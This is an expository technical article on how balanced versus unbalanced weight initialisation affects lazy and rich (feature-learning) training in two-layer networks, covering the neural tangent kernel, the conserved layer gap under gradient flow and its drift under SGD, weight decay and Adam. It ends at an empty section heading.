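# Balanced weight initialisation and feature learning in neural networks

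## Two-layer networks and the difference between lazy and rich training

Balanced weight initialisation starts a neural network's training with the weights into each hidden neuron matching in size the weights out of it. According to one line of theory, this favours feature learning, in which the network fits its data by building new internal features, whereas an unbalanced start would let it fit the same data with the features it began with. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, supported this claim for linear networks but found that some unbalanced starts produce features faster in nonlinear networks.

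A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, step by step, to reduce the error on a set of examples. Initialisation sets their values before the first step, usually at random. These starting values matter because a large network typically has far more weights than it needs to fit the examples. Many settings of the weights therefore fit equally well, and the starting values influence which one training reaches.

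### The network and its training

The simplest network in which the question arises has two layers of weights with one layer of $h$ hidden neurons between them:

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{h} a_k\,\sigma(w_k^\top x)$$

The input $x$ is a list of numbers. Hidden neuron $k$ multiplies them by its input weights $w_k$, adds up the products, and applies a fixed activation function $\sigma$ to the sum. The output weight $a_k$ scales the result in the final sum. In a linear network $\sigma(z)=z$. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, so a neuron outputs zero whenever its sum is negative. The network's features are the values $\sigma(w_k^\top x)$. A two-layer network can acquire new features only by changing the input weights $w$, because changing the output weights $a$ only recombines existing features.

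Most of the theory uses the squared loss, $L=\frac12\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, over training inputs $x_i$ with targets $y_i$. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers $L$. Gradient flow is the limit of ever smaller steps, in which the weights move continuously: $\dot\theta_p=-\eta_p\,\partial L/\partial\theta_p$, where $\theta_p$ is a weight, $\eta_p$ is its learning rate and the dot means rate of change over time. Real training takes finite steps on random batches of examples, and Kunin and colleagues list leaving out both effects among the limitations of their theory.

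Working out the gradient gives $\dot\theta_p=\eta_p\sum_i (y_i-f(x_i))\,\partial f(x_i)/\partial\theta_p$. The output at some input $x$ changes because all the weights change, so the chain rule gives

$$\dot f(x)=\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,(y_i-f(x_i)),\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\sum_p \eta_p\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

The function $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It measures how far a training step on $x'$ moves the output at $x$. For the two-layer network, with one learning rate for each layer, it is

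$$\Theta(x,x')=\sum_k\Big[\eta_a\,\sigma(w_k^\top x)\,\sigma(w_k^\top x')+\eta_w\,a_k^2\,\sigma'(w_k^\top x)\,\sigma'(w_k^\top x')\,x^\top x'\Big].$$

The term with $\eta_a$ comes from training the output weights, and the term with $\eta_w$ comes from training the input weights. The factor $a_k^2$ makes the balance between them depend on the relative size of the layers. The larger a neuron's output weight, the more of the learning comes from training its input weights.

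If $\Theta$ stayed constant, the equation for $f$ would be linear, and training would amount to kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Jacot and colleagues proved that the NTK stays constant in the limit of infinitely many hidden neurons.

### Lazy training

Infinite width is only one way to get this behaviour. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) compares any smooth model $h(w)$ with its linearisation around the starting weights $w_0$, $\bar h(w)=h(w_0)+Dh(w_0)(w-w_0)$, where $Dh$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. At first, training the model and training its linearisation give nearly the same path. Training is called lazy when the two paths stay close until training stops, which is less expected.

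A model with a single weight $u$ shows the effect of multiplying the output by a factor $\alpha$ when the initial output is zero. Let $h(u)=u^2-1$, start at $u=1$, and set the target for $\alpha h(u)$ to 3. With $\alpha=1$, the weight has to reach 2, which doubles the slope of $h$, $2u$. With $\alpha=100$, the scaled output reaches 3 when $u^2=1.03$, so $u$ ends at about 1.015 and the slope rises by 1.5%. Because the slope hardly changes, the model stays close to its linearisation at $u=1$.

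The general argument runs the same way. Chizat and colleagues divide the loss $R$ by $\alpha^2$, which keeps the speed of fitting comparable as $\alpha$ grows, and gradient flow then moves the weights according to

$$\dot w=-\frac1\alpha\,Dh(w)^\top\,\nabla R(\alpha h(w)).$$

Because the output starts at zero, the error signal $\nabla R$ has the same initial value whatever $\alpha$ is. The weights therefore move at a speed of order $1/\alpha$, and within a fixed training time they travel a distance of order $1/\alpha$. The derivatives $Dh$ drift by a similar amount, which separates the weights from those of the linearised model by only $O(1/\alpha^2)$. Multiplied by $\alpha$, that leaves a gap of $O(1/\alpha)$ between the two outputs. For the squared loss with target $y^*$ there is also a simple criterion:

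$$\kappa=\|h(w_0)-y^*\|\,\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2}\ll 1,$$

where $D^2h$ holds the second derivatives. The criterion is sufficient for laziness, though not necessary. In the toy case $\kappa$ is 1.5 at $\alpha=1$ and 0.015 at $\alpha=100$.

It matters that the output starts at zero, because a large $\alpha$ would otherwise put it far from the target, and the weights would have to move to bring it back. Chizat and colleagues get an exact zero in two-layer networks by creating the hidden neurons in pairs with identical input weights and opposite output weights, so that each pair cancels. Kunin and colleagues use the same method.

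Chizat and colleagues also asked whether lazy training could explain why image-recognition networks work so well. They trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and raised $\alpha$ in steps from 1 to $10^7$. Accuracy dropped and then levelled off. In a further test with widened networks, the ordinary VGG-11 reached 89.7% accuracy on unseen images and the linearised one 61.7%; for a ResNet, a more modern design, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. These gaps probably overstate how much accuracy lazy training loses in general. The linearised networks fitted only 61% and 55% of their own training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a badly conditioned optimisation problem, and they cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%. Even so, it seems safe to say that lazy training does not explain the ordinary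 networks' good performance.

### Rich training and small initial weights

Rich training, or feature learning, is harder to define. Kunin and colleagues remark that the usual definition amounts to "not lazy". In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say that the definition is much debated, but that everyone agrees the hidden activations for a given input must at least change from their initial values.

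In a two-layer linear or ReLU network, multiplying every weight by $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda^2$. Doubling all the initial weights therefore acts like quadrupling $\alpha$, provided the initial output stays bounded, and shrinking them acts like reducing $\alpha$.

While the weights are small, the network's output is close to zero, so the errors $y_i-f(x_i)$ are close to the targets. The training signal for a neuron's input weights $w_k$ is then proportional to $a_k\sum_i \sigma'(w_k^\top x_i)\,y_i\,x_i$, and the data determine its direction. If $w_k$ starts tiny, the training updates soon outweigh its random initial value and the neuron ends up pointing in that direction, whereas a large initial $w_k$ changes only slightly and remains essentially random. Every gradient vanishes when all the weights are exactly zero, so a network that starts very near zero stays there for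 a while before its loss falls, which gives rich training its typical S-shaped learning curve.

Two teacher–student experiments show the contrast. In each, a small "teacher" network with known weights labels the data and a larger "student" is trained to match it, so one can check whether the student finds the teacher's features. Simon and colleagues trained a student with 200 hidden ReLU neurons on two-dimensional inputs labelled by a teacher with three, changing only a multiplier on the student's output. With the multiplier at 0.1, the student's input weights grew and clustered around the teacher's three directions. With the multiplier at 30, the weights barely moved, though the loss still fell. Chizat and colleagues varied the size of the initial weights instead, using 100-dimensional inputs, 1,000 examples, 50 hidden neurons and ten repetitions. The error on new data rose with the size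 of the initial weights until it reached a plateau, where it exactly matched the linearised model's.

### Overall scale and relative scale

Everything so far concerns the overall scale of the weights. Balance concerns their relative scale, meaning how large the output weights are compared with the input weights. For example, the linear network $f(x)=w_2w_1x$ has one input and one hidden neuron. It is balanced when initialised at $w_1=w_2=0.001$ and also at $w_1=w_2=5$, but the product $w_2w_1$ is one millionth in the first case and 25 in the second.

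Starting the weights at 5 or at 0.001 leads to very different training. In the network $f(x)=(w_2w_1-v_2v_1)x$, a second neuron with weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ cancels the first when all four weights start at the same value, so the initial output is zero. When the network is trained on the single example $x=1$, $y=1$ by gradient flow with equal learning rates, the first neuron's two weights stay equal and grow, while the second neuron's two weights stay equal and shrink by the same factor. From 5, the weights need only reach 5.05 and 4.95, since $5.05^2-4.95^2=1$, and this 1% change makes the training lazy. From 0.001, the first neuron's weights have to grow a thousandfold, to about 1, while the second neuron's shrink to about a millionth, so the training is rich. Each neuron is balanced in both cases, so balance alone does not determine the regime, and any claim that it favours rich training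 must also address the overall scale of the weights.

Kunin and colleagues separate the overall scale from the relative scale by giving each neuron an input weight vector of length $\tau/\alpha$ and an output weight of $\pm\alpha\tau$. (Their $\alpha$ sets the ratio between the layers and is not the output multiplier of Chizat and colleagues.) The product of the two sizes is $\tau^2$ for any $\alpha$, so $\tau$ sets the overall scale. The relative scale is $\delta=\tau^2(\alpha^2-\alpha^{-2})$, the squared output weight minus the squared length of the input weight vector. Gradient flow keeps this difference constant. For example, with $\tau=0.1$ and $\delta=1$, the output weight has size about 1 and the input weight vector has length about 0.01.

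### Three signs of rich training

Deciding whether a given run was rich takes a measurement, and the experiments on balance rely on several that need not agree.

Kernel distance compares the NTK at two times. Let $K_t$ be the matrix of NTK values between all pairs of training inputs at time $t$. The kernel distance is then

$$S(0,t)=1-\frac{\langle K_0,K_t\rangle}{\|K_0\|_F\,\|K_t\|_F},$$

one minus the cosine similarity of the two matrices when each is read as a long list of numbers. Lazy training keeps it near zero, and rich training takes it well above. No universal threshold separates the two. If the kernel on $n$ examples starts as the identity matrix and collapses onto a single direction, $S$ comes to $1-1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.29 for two examples and 0.90 for a hundred. The measure also ignores changes in size. In the scalar example above the kernel is always a multiple of $xx'$, so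 the kernel distance is exactly zero for both starts, even though the kernel grows 500,000-fold from the small one.

Changes in activation patterns are another sign of rich training, available only in networks with on–off neurons such as ReLU. The measure is the share of neuron–input pairs that flip between on and off from the start of training to a later point. Kunin and colleagues report this share as a Hamming distance. Chizat and colleagues report the share that has not flipped, which was 100% on average in their linearised networks. Because the kernel weights each neuron by $a_k^2$, it changes shape when some neurons grow much more than others, even if every neuron stays on for the same inputs. The distance the weights travel does not determine how much the kernel or the patterns change. In some of the unbalanced ReLU networks that Kunin and colleagues trained, a large share of the patterns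 flipped although the weights hardly moved.

A third sign is task structure in the final hidden representation, meaning that inputs the task treats alike have similar hidden activations after training. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) studied this in *From Lazy to Rich*, using linear networks and a small task in which living things form a hierarchy. When one layer starts much larger than the other, the NTK stays fixed, so training is lazy by the kernel measure, but the smaller layer still ends up encoding the hierarchy. They called this the semi-structured lazy regime.

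For nonlinear networks, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) built a measure of this third kind in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*. It compares the features of the last hidden layer with the functions the network outputs, and it is zero when the layer holds only the directions the outputs need. They compared it with a kernel-based measure in a case designed to involve almost no learning, using a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with strong weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights). Accuracy stayed at chance, about 10%. The similarity of the last-layer kernel to its initial state fell from 1.0 to 0.20, which would normally count as rich training, while their own measure went to 1.0, its laziest value. A weakness of their measure is that it uses only the state of the network at one moment, so a network that began with task-shaped features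 would count as rich without having changed at all.

### Rich training and generalisation

None of these signs measures accuracy on new data, and a rich network can do worse than a lazy one. Nam and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST images whose first ten pixels encoded the correct label. In the test images, those pixels encoded a random label. The fully trained, rich network built its features around the ten pixels and generalised poorly. A network in which only the last layer was trained had to use the whole image, and did better. They also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, once with correct labels and once with fully shuffled ones. The two networks were about equally rich, scoring 0.031 and 0.034 on their measure of richness, but test accuracy was 95.0% with correct labels and 9.5% with shuffled ones.

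Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, found much the same with the NTK. The amount by which the kernel changed in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones. On staircase functions, a family of synthetic targets, the kernel changed more with true labels than with shuffled ones once there were about 3,000 examples, but rescaling the network's output erased the difference and left the generalisation error largely unchanged. They propose separating the strength of feature learning from the quality of the features, which they measure as the network's advantage over kernel regression with its own NTK.

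The advantage of learning new features evidently depends on the task. On the staircase functions, the networks outperformed their kernels by orders of magnitude beyond roughly 1,000 examples, whereas on CIFAR-10 the kernel performed about as well as the network until about 10,000. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for some task parameters, regimes between lazy and rich generalise best.

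## Why the gap between input and output weights stays fixed during training

Gradient flow never changes a neuron's relative scale δ, the squared output weight minus the squared length of the input weights. This follows from a symmetry of the network and holds for any training set. In practice, δ drifts because training takes finite steps on random batches, often with further modifications. The drift is usually towards balance in the simplest models, but in larger networks it can also be away from balance.

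### The rescaling symmetry

A hidden neuron contributes $a\,\sigma(w^\top x)$ to the output. If $w^\top x=3$ and $a=1$, a linear or ReLU neuron contributes 3. Doubling the input weights and halving the output weight gives $0.5\times 6$, which is also 3. Multiplying the input weights by any $c>0$ and dividing the output weight by $c$ leaves the contribution unchanged, because $\sigma(cz)=c\,\sigma(z)$ for both activation functions. How a neuron's size is split between its input and output weights therefore cannot be determined from the network's outputs. A sigmoid neuron lacks this symmetry because doubling its input does not double its output.

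The settings $(cw,\,a/c)$ form a curve in the space of weights, and the loss is constant along it. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the curve, so gradient flow always moves at right angles to it. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) proved more generally that symmetries of the loss give rise to quantities that gradient flow keeps constant. They compare this to Noether's theorem, which links symmetries of a physical system to conserved quantities such as energy and momentum.

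### Deriving the conservation law

Write $g_a=\partial L/\partial a$ and $g_w=\partial L/\partial w$. The symmetry means that $L(cw,\,a/c)=L(w,a)$ for every $c>0$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and setting $c=1$ gives

$$w^\top g_w-a\,g_a=0.$$

Gradient flow with equal learning rates sets $\dot a=-g_a$ and $\dot w=-g_w$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(a^2-\|w\|^2\right)=2a\dot a-2w^\top\dot w=-2\left(a\,g_a-w^\top g_w\right)=0.$$

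In a neuron with one input weight $w$ and one output weight $a$, each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor, so $\dot a=sw$ and $\dot w=sa$ for some common signal $s$. If $a=1$ and $w=3$, then $a$ changes three times as fast as $w$, but $w$ is three times as large, so $a^2$ and $w^2$ change at the same rate, $6s$. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this mutual scaling of the layers the dynamical feedback principle.

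The derivation uses nothing about the data, the other layers or the loss function, except that the loss depends on the weights through the network's output. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that the gap stays fixed for every hidden neuron in fully connected networks of any depth with linear, ReLU or leaky ReLU activations. (Leaky ReLU shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero.) When a neuron feeds several outputs, $a^2$ becomes the squared length of its vector of output weights. Summing the result over the neurons in a layer shows that the difference between the total squared weights of neighbouring layers also stays constant. Du and colleagues extended this layer-level version to convolutional networks.

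If δ is positive, the law keeps $a^2$ at or above δ, so the output weight can never reach zero or change sign. If δ is negative, the input weights can never all reach zero, but the output weight can change sign.

### The stronger law for linear networks

Linear networks have a much larger symmetry. Let $W_1$ hold the input weights, with one row for each hidden neuron, and $W_2$ the output weights, with one column for each. The output $W_2W_1x$ stays the same if $W_1$ becomes $GW_1$ and $W_2$ becomes $W_2G^{-1}$ for any invertible matrix $G$, which can mix neurons as well as rescale them. Writing $E$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $W_2W_1$, gradient flow gives

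$$\dot W_1=-W_2^\top E,\qquad \dot W_2=-EW_1^\top .$$

Substituting these into the derivatives of $W_1W_1^\top$ and $W_2^\top W_2$ gives the same result for both, $-W_2^\top EW_1^\top-W_1E^\top W_2$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top\right)=0.$$

The diagonal entries of this matrix are the gaps δ of the individual neurons. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two neurons' output weights minus the inner product of their input weights. With 100 hidden neurons, the matrix has up to 5,050 separate constants. A ReLU network of the same size has only the 100 on the diagonal, because mixing two neurons before the ReLU changes the function. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, confirm that two-layer linear and ReLU networks have no other quantities that gradient flow conserves for every dataset.

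Du and colleagues note that earlier work had proved the matrix law for networks that are linear throughout, whereas their proof needs only two neighbouring layers with no nonlinearity between them. In a special case that matters for the theory of linear networks, the matrix starts as $\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and remains $\lambda I$ throughout training. Dominé and colleagues call such networks λ-balanced, and in them every neuron has the same gap λ.

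### Learning rates as part of the balance

If the output weights learn at rate $\eta_a$ and the input weights at rate $\eta_w$, then $a^2$ changes at the rate $-2\eta_a a\,g_a$ and $\|w\|^2$ at the rate $-2\eta_w w^\top g_w$. These are no longer equal, but weighting each square by the other layer's learning rate makes them equal again. The constant is now

$$\delta=\eta_w a^2-\eta_a\|w\|^2,$$

which is the general definition that Kunin and colleagues use in *Get rich quick*. They call a start upstream when δ is positive, because the earlier layer then learns faster, and downstream when it is negative. The two terms of δ also set the sizes of the two terms in a neuron's NTK.

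Whether a network is balanced therefore depends on its learning rates as well as the sizes of its weights. With $a=1$ and $\|w\|=1$, equal learning rates of 1 give $\delta=0$, but raising $\eta_w$ to 4 gives $\delta=3$. With $a=1$ and $\|w\|=2$, setting $\eta_w=4$ and $\eta_a=1$ gives $\delta=0$ even though the weights differ in size.

Gradient flow with learning rates $\eta_a$ on $a$ and $\eta_w$ on $w$ is equivalent to gradient flow with a rate of 1 on $\tilde a=a/\sqrt{\eta_a}$ and $\tilde w=w/\sqrt{\eta_w}$, in a network whose output is multiplied by $\sqrt{\eta_a\eta_w}$. Raising one layer's learning rate therefore has the same effect as starting that layer with smaller weights and scaling up the output to compensate.

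### Why small starts end nearly balanced

The law fixes the difference between the squared weights, and their ratio can still change a great deal. Take equal learning rates of 1 and a neuron with $a=0.01$ and $\|w\|=0.03$. The squares are 0.0001 and 0.0009, a ratio of 1 to 9, and $\delta=-0.0008$. Let $m=|a|\,\|w\|$ be the size of the neuron's contribution. Solving for the two squares gives

$$a^2=\frac{\sqrt{\delta^2+4m^2}+\delta}{2},\qquad \|w\|^2=\frac{\sqrt{\delta^2+4m^2}-\delta}{2}.$$

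When training has raised $m$ to 1, the squares are about 0.9996 and 1.0004. Their ratio moves most of the way towards 1 early on. It is already down to about 1.2 when $m$ reaches 0.004, where the neuron still contributes almost nothing.

A neuron with weights 100 times larger, $a=1$ and $\|w\|=3$, has the same ratio at the start but a gap δ of −8. If training then brings $m$ down from 3 to 1, $a^2$ and $\|w\|^2$ end at about 0.12 and 8.12, and the neuron is more lopsided than before. The effect of δ depends on how large it is compared with the size the neuron has to reach, so the automatic balancing in the subtitle of Du, Hu and Lee's paper depends on a small overall scale at initialisation.

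Du and colleagues tested this by training a ReLU network with 1,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten outputs on 1,000 examples by gradient descent. In one run they gave all the weights the same variance, so the squared norms of the three layers started at about 10, 1 and 0.1. After 10,000 steps the squared norms were 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. The ratio of the largest to the smallest fell from about 100 to 1.2, while the gap between the first two layers moved only from about 9 to 9.85. In another run they chose the variances so that all three squared norms started at about 0.1, and these ended at 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68.

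Balance matters for optimisation because when one layer's weights are tiny and the other's are huge, a small change in the tiny weights can change the gradient drastically, which makes convergence hard to prove. A gap that starts small and stays constant prevents this. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists several convergence proofs for linear networks that rely on a constant or small gap.

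### Finite steps

A single step of size $\eta$ replaces $a$ by $a-\eta g_a$ and $w$ by $w-\eta g_w$. Expanding the squares leaves three terms. The term in $\eta$ vanishes by the symmetry, so the step changes δ by

$$\eta^2\left(g_a^2-\|g_w\|^2\right).$$

Covering a given training time takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, so the total drift is roughly proportional to $\eta$.

The sign of the drift depends on the gradients. For a network with one output, let $r$ be the sum of $(f(x_i)-y_i)\,x_i$ over the examples that switch the neuron on. Then $g_a=w^\top r$ and $g_w=a\,r$, and the change in δ is $\eta^2\left[(w^\top r)^2-a^2\|r\|^2\right]$, which is at most $-\eta^2\|r\|^2\delta$. A positive gap therefore always shrinks, at least until it crosses zero. A negative gap can move toward zero or further from it. For example, it moves further away when $w$ is perpendicular to $r$,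 because the change is then $-\eta^2a^2\|r\|^2$.

With a single input there are no angles to consider, and each gradient descent step multiplies δ by exactly $1-\eta^2r^2$. Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, analysed this case for linear networks with one input, one output and any number of hidden neurons. They proved that, for step sizes below an explicit limit, gradient descent ends with a smaller gap than gradient flow, but never zero. For example, for one neuron with $a=2$ and $w=0$, trained on $x=1$, $y=1$, gradient flow keeps the gap at 4, while gradient descent ends at about 3.94 with a step size of 0.1 and about 3.06 with a step size of 0.4. They also found that the runs that shrink the gap most tend to converge most slowly.

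Larger steps bring in another mechanism. Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum where the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, exceeds $2/\eta$. Neural networks often train close to this threshold, with the weights oscillating, a state known as the edge of stability. In the single-input model with target $y$, the sharpness at a minimum is $a^2+w^2=\sqrt{\delta^2+4y^2}$, which is smallest when the neuron is balanced. Training can therefore settle only where

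$$|\delta|\le 2\sqrt{1/\eta^2-y^2}.$$

Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, showed that the gap in this model shrinks while the weights oscillate and stops changing once the oscillation stops. Their three runs, with $y=1$ and step sizes of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.96, each ended at the stability limit, which works out to gaps of about 0.97, 0.66 and 0.58.

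They also trained a ReLU network with three hidden neurons, in which some gaps drifted up and others down. Their formula predicted these drifts accurately, but it applies only while the oscillation doesn't change any neuron's activation pattern. In their longer runs, that condition failed within ten steps.

*Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes a result of Ghosh and colleagues that large learning rates reduce the gap between layers in deep linear networks. It adds that this effect is prominent only when the network starts highly unbalanced, and that gradient descent and gradient flow behave alike from balanced or near-zero starts. With small enough steps, the gap hardly changes. Du and colleagues proved that the gap stays small throughout training when gradient descent factorises a matrix from a small random start with steadily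 decreasing step sizes.

### Random batches

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of examples. The rescaling symmetry holds for the loss on every example, so $a\,g_a=w^\top g_w$ holds for every batch. Noise from batch sampling therefore affects δ only through the $\eta^2$ term. That term matters over long runs because the gradients of individual batches usually stay nonzero after the average loss has stopped falling.

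Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out the resulting drift. For one input weight and one output weight, with batch size $S$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left|a^2-w^2\right|=-\frac{\eta}{S}\,C\left|a^2-w^2\right|,$$

where $C$ is the variance, across examples, of the derivative of the loss with respect to the product $aw$. Any lasting noise thus drives the gap to zero, given enough time. If the network fits every example exactly, however, $C$ is zero and the drift stops. Noise of a different kind would not have this effect: when Ziyin and colleagues added independent random noise to each weight instead, the gap grew without limit.

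With more weights, the drift caused by SGD stops when the gradient noise is equal in the two layers, even if the weights are not. Ziyin and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 20 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and 20 outputs to reproduce its input, with random noise added to the targets. The gradient noise in the two layers became equal, but the norms of the layers became only approximately equal.

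### Weight decay and normalisation

Weight decay adds a steady pull of every weight towards zero. With strength $\gamma$ and equal learning rates, gradient flow becomes $\dot a=-g_a-\gamma a$ and $\dot w=-g_w-\gamma w$. The gradient terms cancel as before, leaving $\dot\delta=-2\gamma\delta$ and so

$$\delta(t)=e^{-2\gamma t}\,\delta(0).$$

Weight decay pulls neurons towards balance because, for a given product $|a|\,\|w\|$, the sum $a^2+\|w\|^2$ is smallest when $|a|=\|w\|$. *PathProx* (2022) shows that every global minimum of a loss with weight decay has balanced neurons. The gap can shrink slowly, though. With a learning rate of 0.1 and $\gamma=10^{-4}$, it takes about 35,000 steps to halve. If the learning rates are unequal, this form of weight decay still pulls $|a|$ and $\|w\|$ together, so the rate-weighted δ does not go to zero.

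*On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) proves that adding noise to the training data and using dropout, which randomly disturbs the neurons during training, also reduce the gap in linear networks.

*Neural Mechanics* puts weight decay and finite steps into one formula:

$$\delta(t)=e^{-2\gamma t}\delta(0)+\eta\int_0^t e^{-2\gamma(t-s)}\left(g_a^2-\|g_w\|^2\right)ds.$$

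Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues tested the formula on VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, trained for 100 passes through Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256. They tracked the difference in squared weights between the fourth and fifth convolutional layers, and the formula matched it almost perfectly. The difference followed a complicated path that depended on the gradients, and it decayed smoothly to zero only when weight decay was strong. This is probably the best evidence here about practical training, and it does not show a general drift towards balance.

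The VGG-16 in that test had no batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's sum to a standard variance across the batch. With batch normalisation, multiplying $w$ by a positive constant doesn't change the network's output, even if $a$ stays the same. The derivation above then gives $w^\top g_w=0$, so gradient flow keeps $\|w\|^2$ constant while $a^2$ can still change, and δ drifts even without finite steps. Finite steps add to this because each one is at right angles to $w$ and so lengthens it.

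### Adam

Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. The conservation law requires $a\,g_a$ and $w^\top g_w$ to cancel, and giving each weight its own step size prevents this.

Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified Adam in which every weight moves at the same speed, in the direction that lowers the loss. For a linear network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, they found that $|a|-|w|$ stays constant instead of $a^2-w^2$. Starting from $a=0.01$ and $w=0.03$, the weights reach about 0.99 and 1.01 when their product is 1. By then $a^2-w^2$ has grown fiftyfold in magnitude, to −0.04, though the neuron is still close to balanced.

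With many inputs, the weights can end up far from balanced. Suppose a neuron has 100 input weights and one output weight, all starting near zero, and no gradient changes sign during training. The simplified Adam moves all 101 weights the same distance, so $\|w\|^2$ ends up about 100 times $a^2$. Marcotte and colleagues found no conserved quantity in the larger two-layer linear networks they checked numerically.

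Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces the difference to Adam's use of a separate step size for each weight. If all weights shared one step size that changed over time, the continuous version of training would follow the same path as gradient flow at a different speed, and the gap would stay constant. Even ordinary Adam can preserve exact balance under special conditions. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) proves this for several optimisers, including Adam, in linear models whose layers start equal and aligned, with identical settings and internal states for every layer. It warns that practical implementations need not preserve balance from other starts.

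## How balance changes the learning of a single hidden neuron

The simplest network in which the balance δ can matter has one hidden neuron, no activation function and several inputs: $f(x)=a\,w^\top x$. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues studied it for initialisations with δ ≥ 0 in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021). Kunin and colleagues extended the analysis to negative δ and solved the training equations exactly for one class of data. The network computes $\beta^\top x$ with $\beta=aw$, so it can fit only what ordinary linear regression can. How β is split into $a$ and $w$ affects only the path that training takes and, when several values of β fit the data perfectly, which of them it reaches.

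### How the function moves

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and let $g=X^\top(X\beta-y)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to β. With both learning rates equal to 1, the chain rule gives $\dot a=-w^\top g$ and $\dot w=-a\,g$. Therefore

$$\dot\beta=a\,\dot w+\dot a\,w=-\left(a^2 I+ww^\top\right)g=-M g.$$

Linear regression trained directly on β would follow $\dot\beta=-g$, so the two-layer form changes the dynamics of β only through the matrix $M$. Training $w$ contributes the $a^2I$ term and can move β in any direction, while training $a$ contributes the $ww^\top$ term and can only lengthen or shorten β.

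The formulas that the conservation law gave for the two squares now remove $a$ and $w$. With $\kappa=\sqrt{\delta^2+4\|\beta\|^2}$, they read $a^2=(\kappa+\delta)/2$ and $\|w\|^2=(\kappa-\delta)/2$. Since $w$ lies along β, $ww^\top$ equals $\|w\|^2$ times $\beta\beta^\top/\|\beta\|^2$, and so

$$M=\frac{\kappa+\delta}{2}\,I+\frac{\kappa-\delta}{2}\,\frac{\beta\beta^\top}{\|\beta\|^2}.$$

When β is not zero, $M$ multiplies the part of the gradient along β by κ and the part at right angles to β by $a^2$. With unequal learning rates, the formula for $M$ stays the same, provided δ has its rate-weighted definition and κ becomes $\sqrt{\delta^2+4\eta_a\eta_w\|\beta\|^2}$.

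Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, derive the same matrix and note that it does not contain the loss or the dataset, which enter the dynamics only through $g$. For a given task, the starting β and the number δ therefore determine the whole path of β.

### Why δ decides whether the kernel can move

For this network the NTK is $\Theta(x,x')=x^\top M x'$, so training is lazy exactly when $M$ stays nearly constant. If the inputs are whitened ($X^\top X=I$, so the input coordinates are uncorrelated and equally large), the kernel distance between two NTK matrices equals the kernel distance between the corresponding matrices $M$.

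Writing $\hat\beta$ for $\beta/\|\beta\|$ and differentiating the formula gives the speed at which $M$ changes:

$$\dot M=\frac{2\|\beta\|}{\kappa}\left(I+\hat\beta\hat\beta^\top\right)\frac{d\|\beta\|}{dt}+\frac{\kappa-\delta}{2}\,\frac{d}{dt}\left(\hat\beta\hat\beta^\top\right).$$

Growth in β changes the kernel with weight $2\|\beta\|/\kappa$, and turning of β changes it with weight $\|w\|^2$. When δ is large and positive, both weights are small, so neither growth nor turning changes the kernel much. When δ is large and negative, the growth weight is small but the turning weight is large. At δ = 0 the weights are 1 and $\|\beta\|$, so both growth and turning change the kernel.

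The table shows the two coefficients in $M$ as training raises $\|\beta\|$ from 0.01 to 1.

| δ | Coefficient of $I$ | Coefficient of $\hat\beta\hat\beta^\top$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.00 → 10.10 | 0.00001 → 0.099 |
| 0 | 0.01 → 1 | 0.01 → 1 |
| −10 | 0.00001 → 0.099 | 10.00 → 10.10 |

At δ = 0, the whole matrix grows a hundredfold. At δ = 10, it stays within about 2% of $10I$, whatever the direction of β. At δ = −10, its size also hardly changes, but it acts almost entirely along β, so it changes a lot if β changes direction.

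A δ of 10 is large only because $\|\beta\|$ stays much smaller than δ. If the target required $\|\beta\|=100$, the coefficient of $I$ would rise from 10 to about 105.

### Size and direction

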